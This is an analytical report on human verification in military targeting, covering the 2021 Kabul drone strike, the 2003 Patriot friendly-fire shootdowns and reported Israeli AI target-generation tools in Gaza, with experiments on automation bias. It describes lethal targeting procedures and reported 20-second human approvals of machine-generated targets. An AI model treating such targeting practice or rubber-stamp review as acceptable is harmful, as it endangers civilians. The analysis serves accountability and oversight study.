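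The best lead was a compound that intelligence linked to ISIS-K planners. On the morning of 29 August, up to six Reaper drones watched it. A white Corolla arrived at 8:52, two men got out and a third handed them a bag, and the drones followed the car when it left. It picked up another man with a bag and stopped at a compound, where the men unloaded bags and jugs. Around that time, the Americans received sensitive intelligence that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies in the city. In the afternoon, several men loaded the car's boot with items that the analysts took for explosives.

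The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker for the American charity Nutrition and Education International. The compound where his passengers had unloaded the car contained one of the charity's offices. At 4:51 he backed into another compound about three kilometres from the airport, the closest he had been to the airport all day. The strike cell, which was in Qatar according to Janes' *USAF inspector general recommends airstrike procedure changes*, fired two minutes later. Its commander had the authority to approve the strike. To limit the danger to civilians, the cell chose a moment when the car was stationary and set a single Hellfire missile to explode inside it. The cell had reported two adult men at the scene. CIVIC, an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, lists the dead as Ahmadi, two other men and seven children, the youngest aged two.

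At a Pentagon briefing the next day, which CNN (2021) broadcast, Major General Hank Taylor said the strike had hit an imminent threat and that "significant secondary explosions" indicated a substantial amount of explosive material in the vehicle. He acknowledged reports of civilian casualties. On 1 September the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, General Mark Milley, called it a "righteous" strike. On 17 September McKenzie withdrew that account. He said the dead were unlikely to have been connected with ISIS-K and the fireball had most likely come from a propane tank behind the car. A second look at the footage had also revealed a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound.

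The reversal came after outside reporting. McKenzie said his investigators had used all available sources, including some of a *New York Times* video investigation. The strike cell had reported a secondary explosion, which seemed to confirm that the car carried a bomb. The initial investigation could conclude only that either explosives or the car's own fuel tank had possibly or probably added to the blast.

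McKenzie insisted that this "was not a rushed strike", since the cell had followed the car for eight hours and compared what it saw with other intelligence. He also said his forces had no time to develop a "pattern of life", meaning a record of the normal movements around a target over a longer period. Both statements can be true, because even eight hours of watching a car is not enough to learn what its driver does on an ordinary working day.

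Sari's elements help to locate the error. The cell gathered plenty of information, and the legal characterization was correct for the facts it believed, since a car carrying a bomb towards the airport would be a military objective. The cell also kept the same car in view all day, but tracking it could not show that it was the Corolla in the intelligence reports. That identification depended on how the analysts interpreted bags, jugs and stops, all of which had innocent explanations.

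McKenzie attributed the decision to the "cumulative force" of the intelligence and observations. An example with invented numbers shows how accumulated evidence can mislead. Suppose that after the visit to the suspect compound, there is a 10 percent chance that the driver is an attacker, or odds of 1 to 9. The analysts then make five more observations, each 1.5 times as likely if he is an attacker as if he is not. If the observations are independent, the odds rise by a factor of 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and the chance becomes 46 percent. But if analysts who expect an attack treat each observation as three times as likely for an attacker, the factor is 3⁵, or 243, and they put the chance at 96 percent. Watching for longer would only make them more confident unless someone corrected how they interpreted each event.

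### The inspector general's review

Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin ordered another investigation, and Lieutenant General Sami Said, the inspector general of the Air Force, presented the results on 3 November 2021. The full report is classified. The public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), is one page long. Said's team interviewed 29 people under oath, 22 of whom had been directly involved, and reconstructed the events without relying on the earlier reviews.

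The team found "no violation of law, including the Law of War". The people involved had genuinely believed that the car was an imminent threat, and Said considered their use of the rules of engagement understandable given what they knew. According to the summary, the deaths resulted from execution errors, communication breakdowns and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for what one already believes. At his briefing, Said described an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, as quoted in Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021).

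According to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*, the video showed a child in the compound two minutes before the launch, but nobody noticed the child at the time. The car had only just arrived, so the cell had very little time to study the new location and decide whether it was empty.

Said recommended procedures to reduce the risk of confirmation bias, better sharing of information during a mission, and a review of how forces check for civilians before a strike, all of which fit the errors made. A procedure against confirmation bias could, for example, assign one analyst to argue that the driver is innocent and ask who occupies each building he visits. That would restore some of the independent testing that quality control provides in the deliberate cycle. It could have saved Ahmadi only if the cell had been willing to listen to such an analyst three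 days after the bombing at the gate.

### The dispute over the finding

Critics objected to the conclusion and the secrecy. The Intercept (2021) wrote that the affair exposed how "razor thin" the evidence for a fatal strike can be, and pointed out that Said had not disclosed the specific intelligence. Just Security's *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report* noted that only one page had been published. In Amnesty International USA's *U.S. Military Denies Misconduct Involved in Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), Daphne Eviatar called the admission that mistakes were made "insufficient" and blamed long-standing problems in military procedure and intelligence analysis. CIVIC called for changes to American targeting policy rather than to this type of operation alone.

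The first defence of the finding is that the law judges attackers on the information reasonably available to them. According to the Pentagon's summary, what is clear now was less clear in real time. Said's team also examined the same intelligence that the strike cell had. Associated Press (2021) quoted an official as saying that the mistake happened despite prudent measures to prevent civilian deaths, and noted that Said had no direct connection to operations in Afghanistan. Corn's objection to condemning an attack by its effects also applies, since the deaths of ten civilians do not by themselves prove that the cell broke the law.

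Much of this is persuasive about individual guilt, since an honest mistake is not a war crime. But the duty to verify includes assessing how reliable the information is, and confirmation bias is a failure in that assessment. The state may breach this duty even if no individual commits a crime.

The public summary does not explain why the available checks were enough. It does not discuss, for instance, whether anyone could have identified the charity's office during the seven hours between the car's first stop there and the strike. A lack of analysts or too many competing threats may have prevented this. McKenzie said the Americans were tracking many other people that day, though nobody else as closely. Without the classified report, outsiders cannot check the investigator's conclusion that the process met the legal standard.

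Said left any decision about discipline to the chain of command. In October 2021 a senior Pentagon official had apologised in testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee and promised the family a condolence payment.

### The civilian-harm programme and its fate

After years of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, Austin adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme in 2022. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* describes its two main parts as advisers within the regional commands and a specialised centre to collect data on strikes. Allam's *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (2026) adds that the strategy called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack.

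*Pentagon explores partially restoring civilian protection program* (Fadel and Bowman, 2026) describes how the specialists examined proposed targets. They watched who went in and out of a building to establish whether it was a headquarters or a school, counted the civilians nearby and considered whether a smaller bomb would be enough. This work supports both target verification and collateral damage estimation. It also gives a force some knowledge of civilian life before a crisis begins, which the Kabul strike cell lacked.

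Pete Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, regarded such measures as a restraint on American forces. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that he asked the senior commanders to choose between cutting the civilian protection programme's staff by 65 percent, keeping a small office in Washington, and abolishing the programme. Nine chose the 65 percent cut to preserve as much of the programme as they could, and two rejected all three options. Central Command warned that cuts would mean "an increased risk of target misidentification". The commanders' preference carries weight because they used the programme and answered in private.

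Hegseth made deeper cuts anyway. Fadel and Bowman put the staff at more than 150 before the cuts and about two dozen afterwards. Truthout's *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, which summarises reporting by the Intercept, states that the specialised centre went from 40 people to nine and Central Command's team from ten to one. ProPublica, however, gives Central Command's full team as 16, and one of its reporters told NPR that the command had lost everyone.

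Turse (2026) says in the original Intercept report, *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database and developed an AI assistant to speed up the work. According to Truthout, personnel now use AI systems, including Palantir's Maven Smart System, to assess the civilian environment around targets. A defense official quoted in The New Republic's *Hegseth Swapped Key Pentagon Office for AI Before Iran War* called Maven a "better layer of protection". Without records of past incidents, the Pentagon will have trouble finding out how often the software or the remaining staff are wrong, though software may well find a school on a map faster than a person can.

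Current and former officials told Allam that the policies would almost certainly have reduced civilian harm over the previous year. Nobody can test that claim directly, and some of those officials may be defending their own work. Lawmakers have also warned that the administration may be violating the law (Rose, 2026, *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say*). The law of war does not require this particular programme, so closing part of it is not in itself a breach. But a military that has dismissed the people who made a check will struggle to argue that the check was not feasible.

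The Pentagon says it considers civilian protection in all phases of planning and "remains committed" to its responsibilities in this area. Some procedural review has continued elsewhere in the department. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Goons Make Admission About His Big Crusade* reports that Southern Command paused its strikes on alleged drug boats in late June 2026, partly to evaluate its procedures. It resumed them in August with new guidance on positive identification, but would not disclose what had changed.

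By the end of August 2026, senior officers had persuaded the Pentagon to consider rebuilding the civilian-harm staff to about 70 people, less than half its former size. Hegseth had not yet approved the plan. ProPublica also reported that the United States would not send a delegation when the international group on civilian harm, which it had founded with the Netherlands in 2023, met at NATO headquarters.

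## Human supervision of an automated weapon in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The strike cell in the Kabul case had eight hours to watch one car, but an air-defence crew may have one minute to judge an object on a radar screen and depends on software to classify it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, crews of the US Army's Patriot system, which fires missiles at aircraft and incoming missiles, shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing three airmen. The dead were allied service members, so the precautions that protect civilians were not directly at issue, but the crews still had to verify a target, and the same mistakes could bring down an airliner.

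### How a Patriot battery decided to fire

A battery's radar detects an object and follows it as a "track". The software compares the track's flight profile with stored criteria and displays a symbol for the type of threat. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the battery sends a coded signal and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies automatically. A missing reply is weak evidence of a threat, since neither an enemy missile nor a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder replies.

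Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, has worked on air defence for more than 35 years. Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes two modes for controlling whether a Patriot battery fires. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise the engagement before the battery fires, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

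Specialists say a human is "in the loop" in semi-automatic mode and "on the loop" in automatic mode. The modes differ most when the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing. An enemy missile may then get through in semi-automatic mode, whereas in automatic mode the battery may destroy a friendly aircraft. In automatic mode, Patriot fits the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon system, although American policy exempts some supervised defensive systems from its special approval procedure.

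Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates lower down, among friendly aircraft, and when the Army introduced it in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode. Crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds in 1991 because ballistic missiles leave too little time for an operator to direct each step. Hawley writes that the apparent success made the Army complacent. He also faults the design for having few "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an automatic engagement without taking it over completely.

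Crews also had good reason to fear missing a missile. In 1991, a software timing error stopped a Patriot battery from intercepting a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents.

### The British Tornado

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British board of inquiry into the shootdown of a Royal Air Force Tornado. At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, the aircraft was returning from Iraq to its base in Kuwait. As the pilot began his descent, a Patriot battery that was looking for ballistic missiles picked up the aircraft. The battery crew's display showed it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, coming directly towards them. The crew checked for an identification friend or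 foe (IFF) reply, received none, and fired. The Patriot missile killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, writes that the battery was in a semi-autonomous mode that required human approval for each engagement. The operator accepted the software's classification and approved the engagement. The crew had about a minute to decide. The British board thought the software would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing.

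The board found that the classification rules were too broad. Programmers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and an aircraft descending to land could match the rules. The board wanted much tighter criteria based on the known threat from Iraq. Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but according to *Machine Failing*, nobody had corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

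Identification friend or foe (IFF) had problems on both the Tornado and the Patriot battery. The board found no firm evidence that the Tornado had answered any IFF signal during its mission, although the ground crew had tested the equipment before departure. The most likely explanation was a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. A reply in Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, would have prevented the engagement. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but it did not have the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The board concluded that the missing codes made the accident more likely. Even with the codes, the battery might still have shot down the aircraft if a power failure had disabled its whole transponder.

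The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The British summary calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning separation from headquarters rather than automatic firing. The board believed that a wider view of the air traffic would have made the crew more likely to recognise the track as a friendly aircraft whose IFF was not working.

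Finally, the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises focused on generic threats and gave them too little practice in spotting false alarms. Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

These causes reinforced one another: the crew's trust in the display mattered more because they had no second source to check it against, and the broad criteria mattered more because the aircraft could not identify itself. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the US military's inquiry found no negligence and concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and the rules of engagement. The British board did not dispute that the crew had followed the rules, but concluded that the rules were not robust enough to prevent a friendly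 aircraft from being mistaken for a missile and attacked.

### Rare mistakes among many friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence across the whole war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and at least eight engagements succeeded. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same period, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one.

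This ratio affects what share of the software's alarms are false. Suppose, hypothetically, that the software detects every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile. It would produce about eight false alarms (41,000 ÷ 5,000) and nine real ones. Almost half of its alarms would be wrong, even though it had classified 99.98 percent of friendly flights correctly. If the enemy had fired 900 missiles, the same eight false alarms would be less than 1 percent of the total.

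The Defense Science Board reached a similar conclusion without this calculation. Patriot's largely automatic procedures suited heavy missile attacks but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Two of Patriot's eleven engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft. A crew can have good reason to trust a system in one war and much less reason in the next, even if the software has not changed.

The board also found that Mode 4 IFF had "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

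### The American F/A-18

Two days after the Tornado shootdown, an American F-16 pilot fired on and destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft. No one was hurt. The battery's crew had left it running automatically while they took cover, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

By then, commanders had begun to look for a way to check engagements before a battery fired, so they ordered units to keep their launchers on standby. A battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready", a safeguard that failed on 2 April.

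In Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, so his order allowed the first available launcher to fire at once. It fired Patriot's newest interceptor, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the target. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 flying nearby, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

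The official summary differs. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command concluded that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile. The first battery reported the track and the command centre accepted it. Seconds later, the other battery also reported a missile. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident", and the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

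The two accounts may be partly compatible. *Machine Failing* explains that when neighboring Patriot radars tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile trajectories, known as "ghost tracks". If that happened here, the second battery's report was not independent confirmation, because the two radars had produced the error together. The operators were then like two reviewers who consult the same faulty database.

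Investigators also disagreed about whether to discipline the people involved. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, though the summary gave no details. A Central Command spokeswoman said no disciplinary action was warranted. But Hawley says an Army board later recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missile after launch. Hawley thought this unfair. He doubts the launch crew knew they had hit the F/A-18 and accuses the board of hindsight bias.

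The standby rule was meant to add a human decision before firing. But in automatic mode the order to prepare and the order to fire had the same effect, and the tactical director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. The Army could have avoided the problem by requiring a separate command to fire after the launchers became ready, though this would have left less time to intercept a real missile.

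### What the military changed

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot engagements, barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, without specific permission for each shot. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to get permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the possible consequences of the order were never tested. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions remained in place.

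The Defense Science Board called for repairs to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft, better sharing of the air picture, and more control for operators, with new software, displays and training to support it. British commanders wanted every aircraft's IFF confirmed after take-off and a cockpit warning for every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out its inquiry's recommendations.

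The Army upgraded Patriot's software and displays and added another layer of oversight to engagement decisions. Instructors began to train crews on incidents like those of 2003 and to teach them how to question the system's classifications. Scharre wrote in 2016 that these problems had been corrected. Hawley disagreed a year later. He said that training had not become much longer, that soldiers still left crew positions before becoming proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests when events did not follow the script. His view deserves more weight on this point because he had studied the crews directly, though he was defending warnings he had given the Army since 1992.

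Identification and network problems have persisted in other air-defence systems. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* describes how the ship repeatedly lost its data link and had missing or outdated identification friend or foe (IFF) information. The crew had classified a friendly jet as an anti-ship missile. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, the carrier group first saw a sign of serious trouble when its military lawyer noticed friendly markings on the jet's track.

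### What a human check adds

The Patriot cases show that requiring a person to approve each attack does not necessarily improve the decision. In the Tornado case, the operator could refuse but had almost no information that would have justified refusing. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. He adds that people are poor at supervising machines that nearly always work, because they must stay alert through long uneventful periods and then understand an unusual situation within seconds.

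Scharre nevertheless sees a strong reason to keep people involved. The conditions that led to the Tornado shootdown could have recurred many times, and fully autonomous batteries might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until they ran out of missiles. People noticed the first mistakes and stopped the system. This benefit came mainly from commanders who had time to think after an accident, too late to save the Tornado's crew. A military that relies on this kind of control must be able to detect a mistake quickly and halt every weapon that might repeat it.

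Analysts also dispute whether better operators could have prevented the shootdowns. Scharre describes them as "normal accidents", the sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that become inevitable when a system is complex and leaves little time to contain errors. *Machine Failing* partly accepts this explanation for the ghost track, but blames the Tornado's loss largely on faults that the Army and its contractors knew about but had not fixed. It doubts that more experienced crews would have helped much, because they would still have had too little time and information to overrule the software.

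The second explanation is more convincing for the Tornado because the weak IFF and the confusion between aircraft and anti-radiation missiles had both appeared in exercises or tests. If the victims had been civilians, an investigator applying the duty to take feasible precautions would have had to examine the people who had years to correct these faults, as well as the operator, who had one minute to act.

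### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. It can lead an operator to act on a false alarm or to miss a danger because no alarm sounded. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces the bias to users, technical design and organisations. All three contributed to the Tornado shootdown, but most experiments on automation bias focus on the user.

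In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran a preregistered target identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more inclined to distrust algorithms. Automation bias appeared among people with a little knowledge, then levelled off among those with the most. Task difficulty, people's general trust in AI, and whether the researchers described the adviser as highly competent also affected the results.

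This pattern suggests that a short introduction to AI could replace distrust with excessive trust. But the researchers did not assign people to different amounts of training, so the differences may have other causes, such as education or interest in technology.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) later used the same experiment in *What is Human in Judgment?* to compare 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each participant first identified a target alone, then received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. This order lets researchers see whether someone abandons a correct answer after bad advice or keeps a wrong one despite good advice.

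The researchers thought officers might over-rely on machines because combat rewards speed, or might be more careful because they study military technology and expect to use it. They found that the cadets were less prone to bias than the public and better at judging when to trust the algorithm. They suggest that military education may help, but acknowledge that the study cannot prove it.

The results call for caution partly because the cadets took the survey in May 2025, about two years or more after the public did, and many people became more familiar with AI in between. The cadets were also volunteers, 236 of the 529 the course director invited, and received a small amount of course credit. The study therefore gives some evidence that future officers are not unusually credulous, but it does not show how often a trained operator would catch a machine's mistake.

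People can also reject correct advice from automated systems, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They say the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overruled it. *Machine Failing* puts more of the blame on the system's confusing displays. It notes that Aegis may have reassigned the airliner's track number to an American aircraft that was landing, which would explain why crew members reported that the airliner was descending. If so, the crew distrusted the correct identification partly because of other information from the same system.

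### From survey participants to trained crews

Research outside the military gives some reason to expect less automation bias among professionals. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the studies that found it used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Participants in online experiments may accept a machine's answer just to finish quickly. The effect was much weaker in three studies of experts doing realistic work, and all four studies that found no bias also used experts on suitable tasks.

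The Patriot operators were professionals doing their own job, and they believed that a missile was about to hit them, so they had a strong incentive to judge correctly. But they lacked time, a second source of information and practice with false alarms. Most survey participants don't work under these conditions, so surveys may overstate bias that comes from indifference and understate bias that comes from stress, fatigue or dependence on a single screen.

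Human review can also be weaker when a system is reliable. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Suppose one system makes 100 errors in 1,000 cases and its alert operators catch 50, while a better system makes 20 and its trusting operators catch two. The better system still leaves fewer errors, 18 instead of 50. But its operators catch only a tenth of the errors, so a commander would be wrong to count on their review as a major safeguard.

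Armies could try several remedies, such as a forced delay, a display of the system's uncertainty, or an independent judgement before the operator sees the machine's answer. The two military experiments do not show which works best, partly because every participant made a first judgement alone, leaving no comparison group without that step. The Tornado inquiry offers some support for delay, since a short wait would probably have changed the classification, but the same wait could be fatal under a real missile attack. A better display might have warned the crew that their Mode 1 codes were missing, so the aircraft's failure to reply was weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed. An independent first judgement would have helped only if the crew could have drawn on information other than the software's own track.

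An army can test these remedies on its own crews by inserting false tracks into unannounced drills and counting how many the operators reject. It could repeat the test with tired crews, broken communications and different time limits. The same method would work at a headquarters where officers review machine-generated targets, even if the reviews are as short as those reported from Gaza.

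## Human approval of machine-generated targets in Gaza

Israel's highest court ruled in 2006 on how carefully the military must check a person before killing him. After the war in Gaza began in 2023, intelligence officers told reporters that they had approved a computer's suggested targets within seconds. The duties the court described apply to Israeli officers whether an analyst or a program proposes the target, though the judges had not considered software.

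### The 2006 judgment

In *Public Committee Against Torture v. Israel*, two human rights organisations asked the Israeli Supreme Court to stop the government's policy of "targeted killings", strikes on people it accused of planning or carrying out attacks. The state's lawyers argued that judges should not review combat operations at all. In December 2006, the court rejected that argument. It held that the lawfulness of each strike depends on its circumstances, so it neither banned nor approved the policy as a whole.

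The judges classified members of the armed groups as civilians who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Someone who fights once and then leaves the group regains protection, but someone who has made the organisation his "home" and attacks repeatedly does not regain it while resting between attacks. Driving ammunition to the place where fighters will use it counts as direct participation, but selling them food or giving them money does not.

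An army therefore has to know what a person does as well as who he is. The court required "most thoroughly verified" information on both, placed a heavy burden of proof on the attacking army, and demanded careful verification in cases of doubt. According to the judgment's summary, the information must also be "strong and convincing". Even then, soldiers should arrest the person instead if they can do so without too much risk to themselves. After a strike, an independent investigation must examine how precisely the army identified its target and what happened in the attack.

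Under the judgment, a strike is lawful only if the army follows the required process. By its reasoning, an army that kills a man on an unchecked tip has acted unlawfully even if he turns out to have been a fighter. A later investigation cannot change whether the strike was lawful when it took place, but the state breaches a further duty if it fails to investigate.

The judges limited their own role. They could not examine strikes in advance, and afterwards they expected mainly to review the investigating committee's findings. In *Israeli Compliance with Legal Guidelines for Targeted Killing* (2020), Rabi and Plaw found strong evidence that Israel had since met the court's requirements for the strikes themselves, but too little information to be sure about proportionality. They doubted the committee's independence and objectivity, and found no evidence that judges had exercised the expected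 oversight.

Rabi and Plaw also argue that Israel's changing view of the legal status of militants has narrowed the judgment's reach. The Israeli military now treats people it identifies as members of an organised armed group as lawful targets, as well as people who participate directly in hostilities (IDF, 2024). Analysts may need less evidence of a person's recent actions to establish membership than to establish direct participation. Software that compares people with known members can help more with identifying members than with determining what a particular person has been doing.

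### What Lavender and Gospel reportedly produced

Much of the public information about two Israeli systems, Lavender and Gospel, comes from +972 Magazine and Local Call, investigative outlets that interviewed anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) summarised their report on Lavender and said it could not verify the claims.

According to the officers, Lavender used data such as social media connections to learn the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many of these characteristics they shared. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point. According to Fortune, the training data also included some civil defence workers. If analysts had labelled these workers as militants, the software would have learned to mark other people with similar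 contacts and routines.

Someone has to choose the cut-off score above which people are marked as targets. Lowering it adds people who have less in common with known militants, and the share of mistakes will probably rise. The officer who sets the cut-off may therefore influence more decisions than any officer who later reviews individual names.

Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets. According to *Israel's Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, it reportedly draws on drone footage, intercepted communications, open sources, and data on the movements of individuals and groups. Its output is said to include an estimate of likely civilian casualties. Media sources described analysts who did no more than confirm a target before passing it to a commander. The Conversation cites +972's description of a system that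 generated targets "almost automatically".

According to the Belgian research institute GRIP (2025), Gospel generates up to 100 targets a day, while human analysts produced about 50 a year. A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly tracked people marked by Lavender and alerted the military when they came home, often to their families.

According to an extract published by Longreads (2024), the army gave officers sweeping approval early in the war to adopt Lavender's lists, without requiring them to check thoroughly why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. One source said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about 20 seconds on each target, only to confirm that he was male. Another, identified as B., said in a passage quoted by Common Dreams that a person had to verify the target for only a few seconds. The officers attributed the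 haste to the length of the list and the low importance of most people on it.

Checking that a target is male would catch cases where the software had marked a woman by mistake, but it would not distinguish a fighter from a male teacher, rescue worker or shopkeeper with a similar pattern of contacts. If 5 percent of the wrongly marked people were women, for example, the check would catch only 5 percent of the errors.

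### The Israeli military's account

The IDF denies that its software selects targets autonomously and denies using it for unlawful strikes. It says a trained analyst must identify each target under the Intelligence Directorate's standing procedure, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification. A third person, an operational commander, then decides whether to attack. The IDF also says staff must assess the expected military advantage and civilian harm for each strike and cannot approve a whole category of strikes at once.

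By this account, Gospel combines separate datasets and suggests objects that are more likely to have a military connection, and the analyst must independently and thoroughly examine the basis for each suggestion. The IDF describes Lavender as a database that organises existing intelligence about members of armed groups, and says that a person's inclusion cannot by itself make him a target. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database" and denied using any AI system to predict whether someone is a terrorist. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

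The IDF argues that the tools reduce mistakes by giving analysts more of the relevant information. This could well be true if analysts use the information properly. Seeing all the records together might help an analyst notice a report that a man has left an armed group, which they might miss when searching several databases by hand. The military went further in a statement quoted by The Jerusalem Post, saying that the tools had "minimized collateral damage".

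In both accounts, a person approves every target. The accounts differ on whether Lavender produces scores or only links records, and on how much checking analysts had to do. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an international law blog post comparing the two accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The accounts may conflict partly because the IDF describes its rules while the anonymous officers describe their work, and a unit can ignore a good rule. But reports that officers were not required to check thoroughly contradict the IDF's description of a binding procedure. The text of the procedure in force in October 2023 and logs of how long officers spent on each file would largely settle the matter. The IDF updates its procedure as needed, so the current text cannot show what officers had to do then.

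The rule against relying solely on the software would be weak on its own, because an officer could claim to have followed it by adding only the fact that a target is male. The procedure's value comes from the required independent examination, which the anonymous officers say they largely skipped.

David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against "jumping to conclusions" because Israel had not given independent access to its system. The National (2024) also quotes him as saying that if things are going wrong, it is because people have set the wrong rules, not because machines are malfunctioning. His warning against blaming software for human choices is fair, but a rule that allowed approval in 20 seconds would also be a human choice. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* likewise accepts that outsiders cannot fully test the claims without access,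 but concludes that the evidence suggests the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

Senior officers debated the quality of intelligence from AI and whether its recommendations received enough scrutiny, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised by The Jerusalem Post. An intelligence official told The Washington Post that an officer must sign off on every recommendation, the NZ Herald reported. A signature shows who took responsibility, but not how long the officer spent on the review or what they read. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools used in Gaza and found that they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, so even a careful officer might have had poor evidence to check.

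### Counting the dead in 2025

Later disputes over casualties bear on whether the military could measure its own errors. In August 2024 it claimed to have killed 17,000 militants, but two months later it said it had killed 14,000 "with high probability". In January 2025 the departing chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, put the number at 20,000. By June an Israeli research centre had cited military sources for a figure of 23,000. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* reports that intelligence sources attributed some of these claims to an older, inaccurate database that had no list of names.

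The 83 percent in that headline covers deaths from the whole campaign, including bystanders killed in attacks on correctly identified fighters, so it is not an error rate for Lavender or Gospel. The figure would also be too high if the database omitted many fighters whom analysts could not name. The changing totals suggest, however, that the military had trouble establishing whom it had killed. The European Institute of the Mediterranean's yearbook, IEMed (2025), lists a lack of assessments after operations among the concerns about the tools.

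The IDF updated its account in October 2026 and continued to deny that either tool had independently generated targets.

### What the reported numbers can show

If officers spent 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 people on the list, they would need about 206 hours. One officer working eight hours a day could finish in 26 days, and ten officers in less than three. If the reported accuracy of 90 percent held for the whole list, 3,700 of the people on it were not militants.

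This calculation assumes that the error rate applies to the people Lavender marked. Lavender reportedly scored almost everyone in Gaza, about two million people, and a 10 percent error rate across all of them would mean about 200,000 errors. That is far more than the 37,000 people on the list and every militant it might have missed combined, so the rate more plausibly applies only to the people marked. It is still uncertain what the officers counted as an error. If they accepted any connection to Hamas as a correct match, someone who worked for its civilian government might count as one, but that work would not make him a lawful target.

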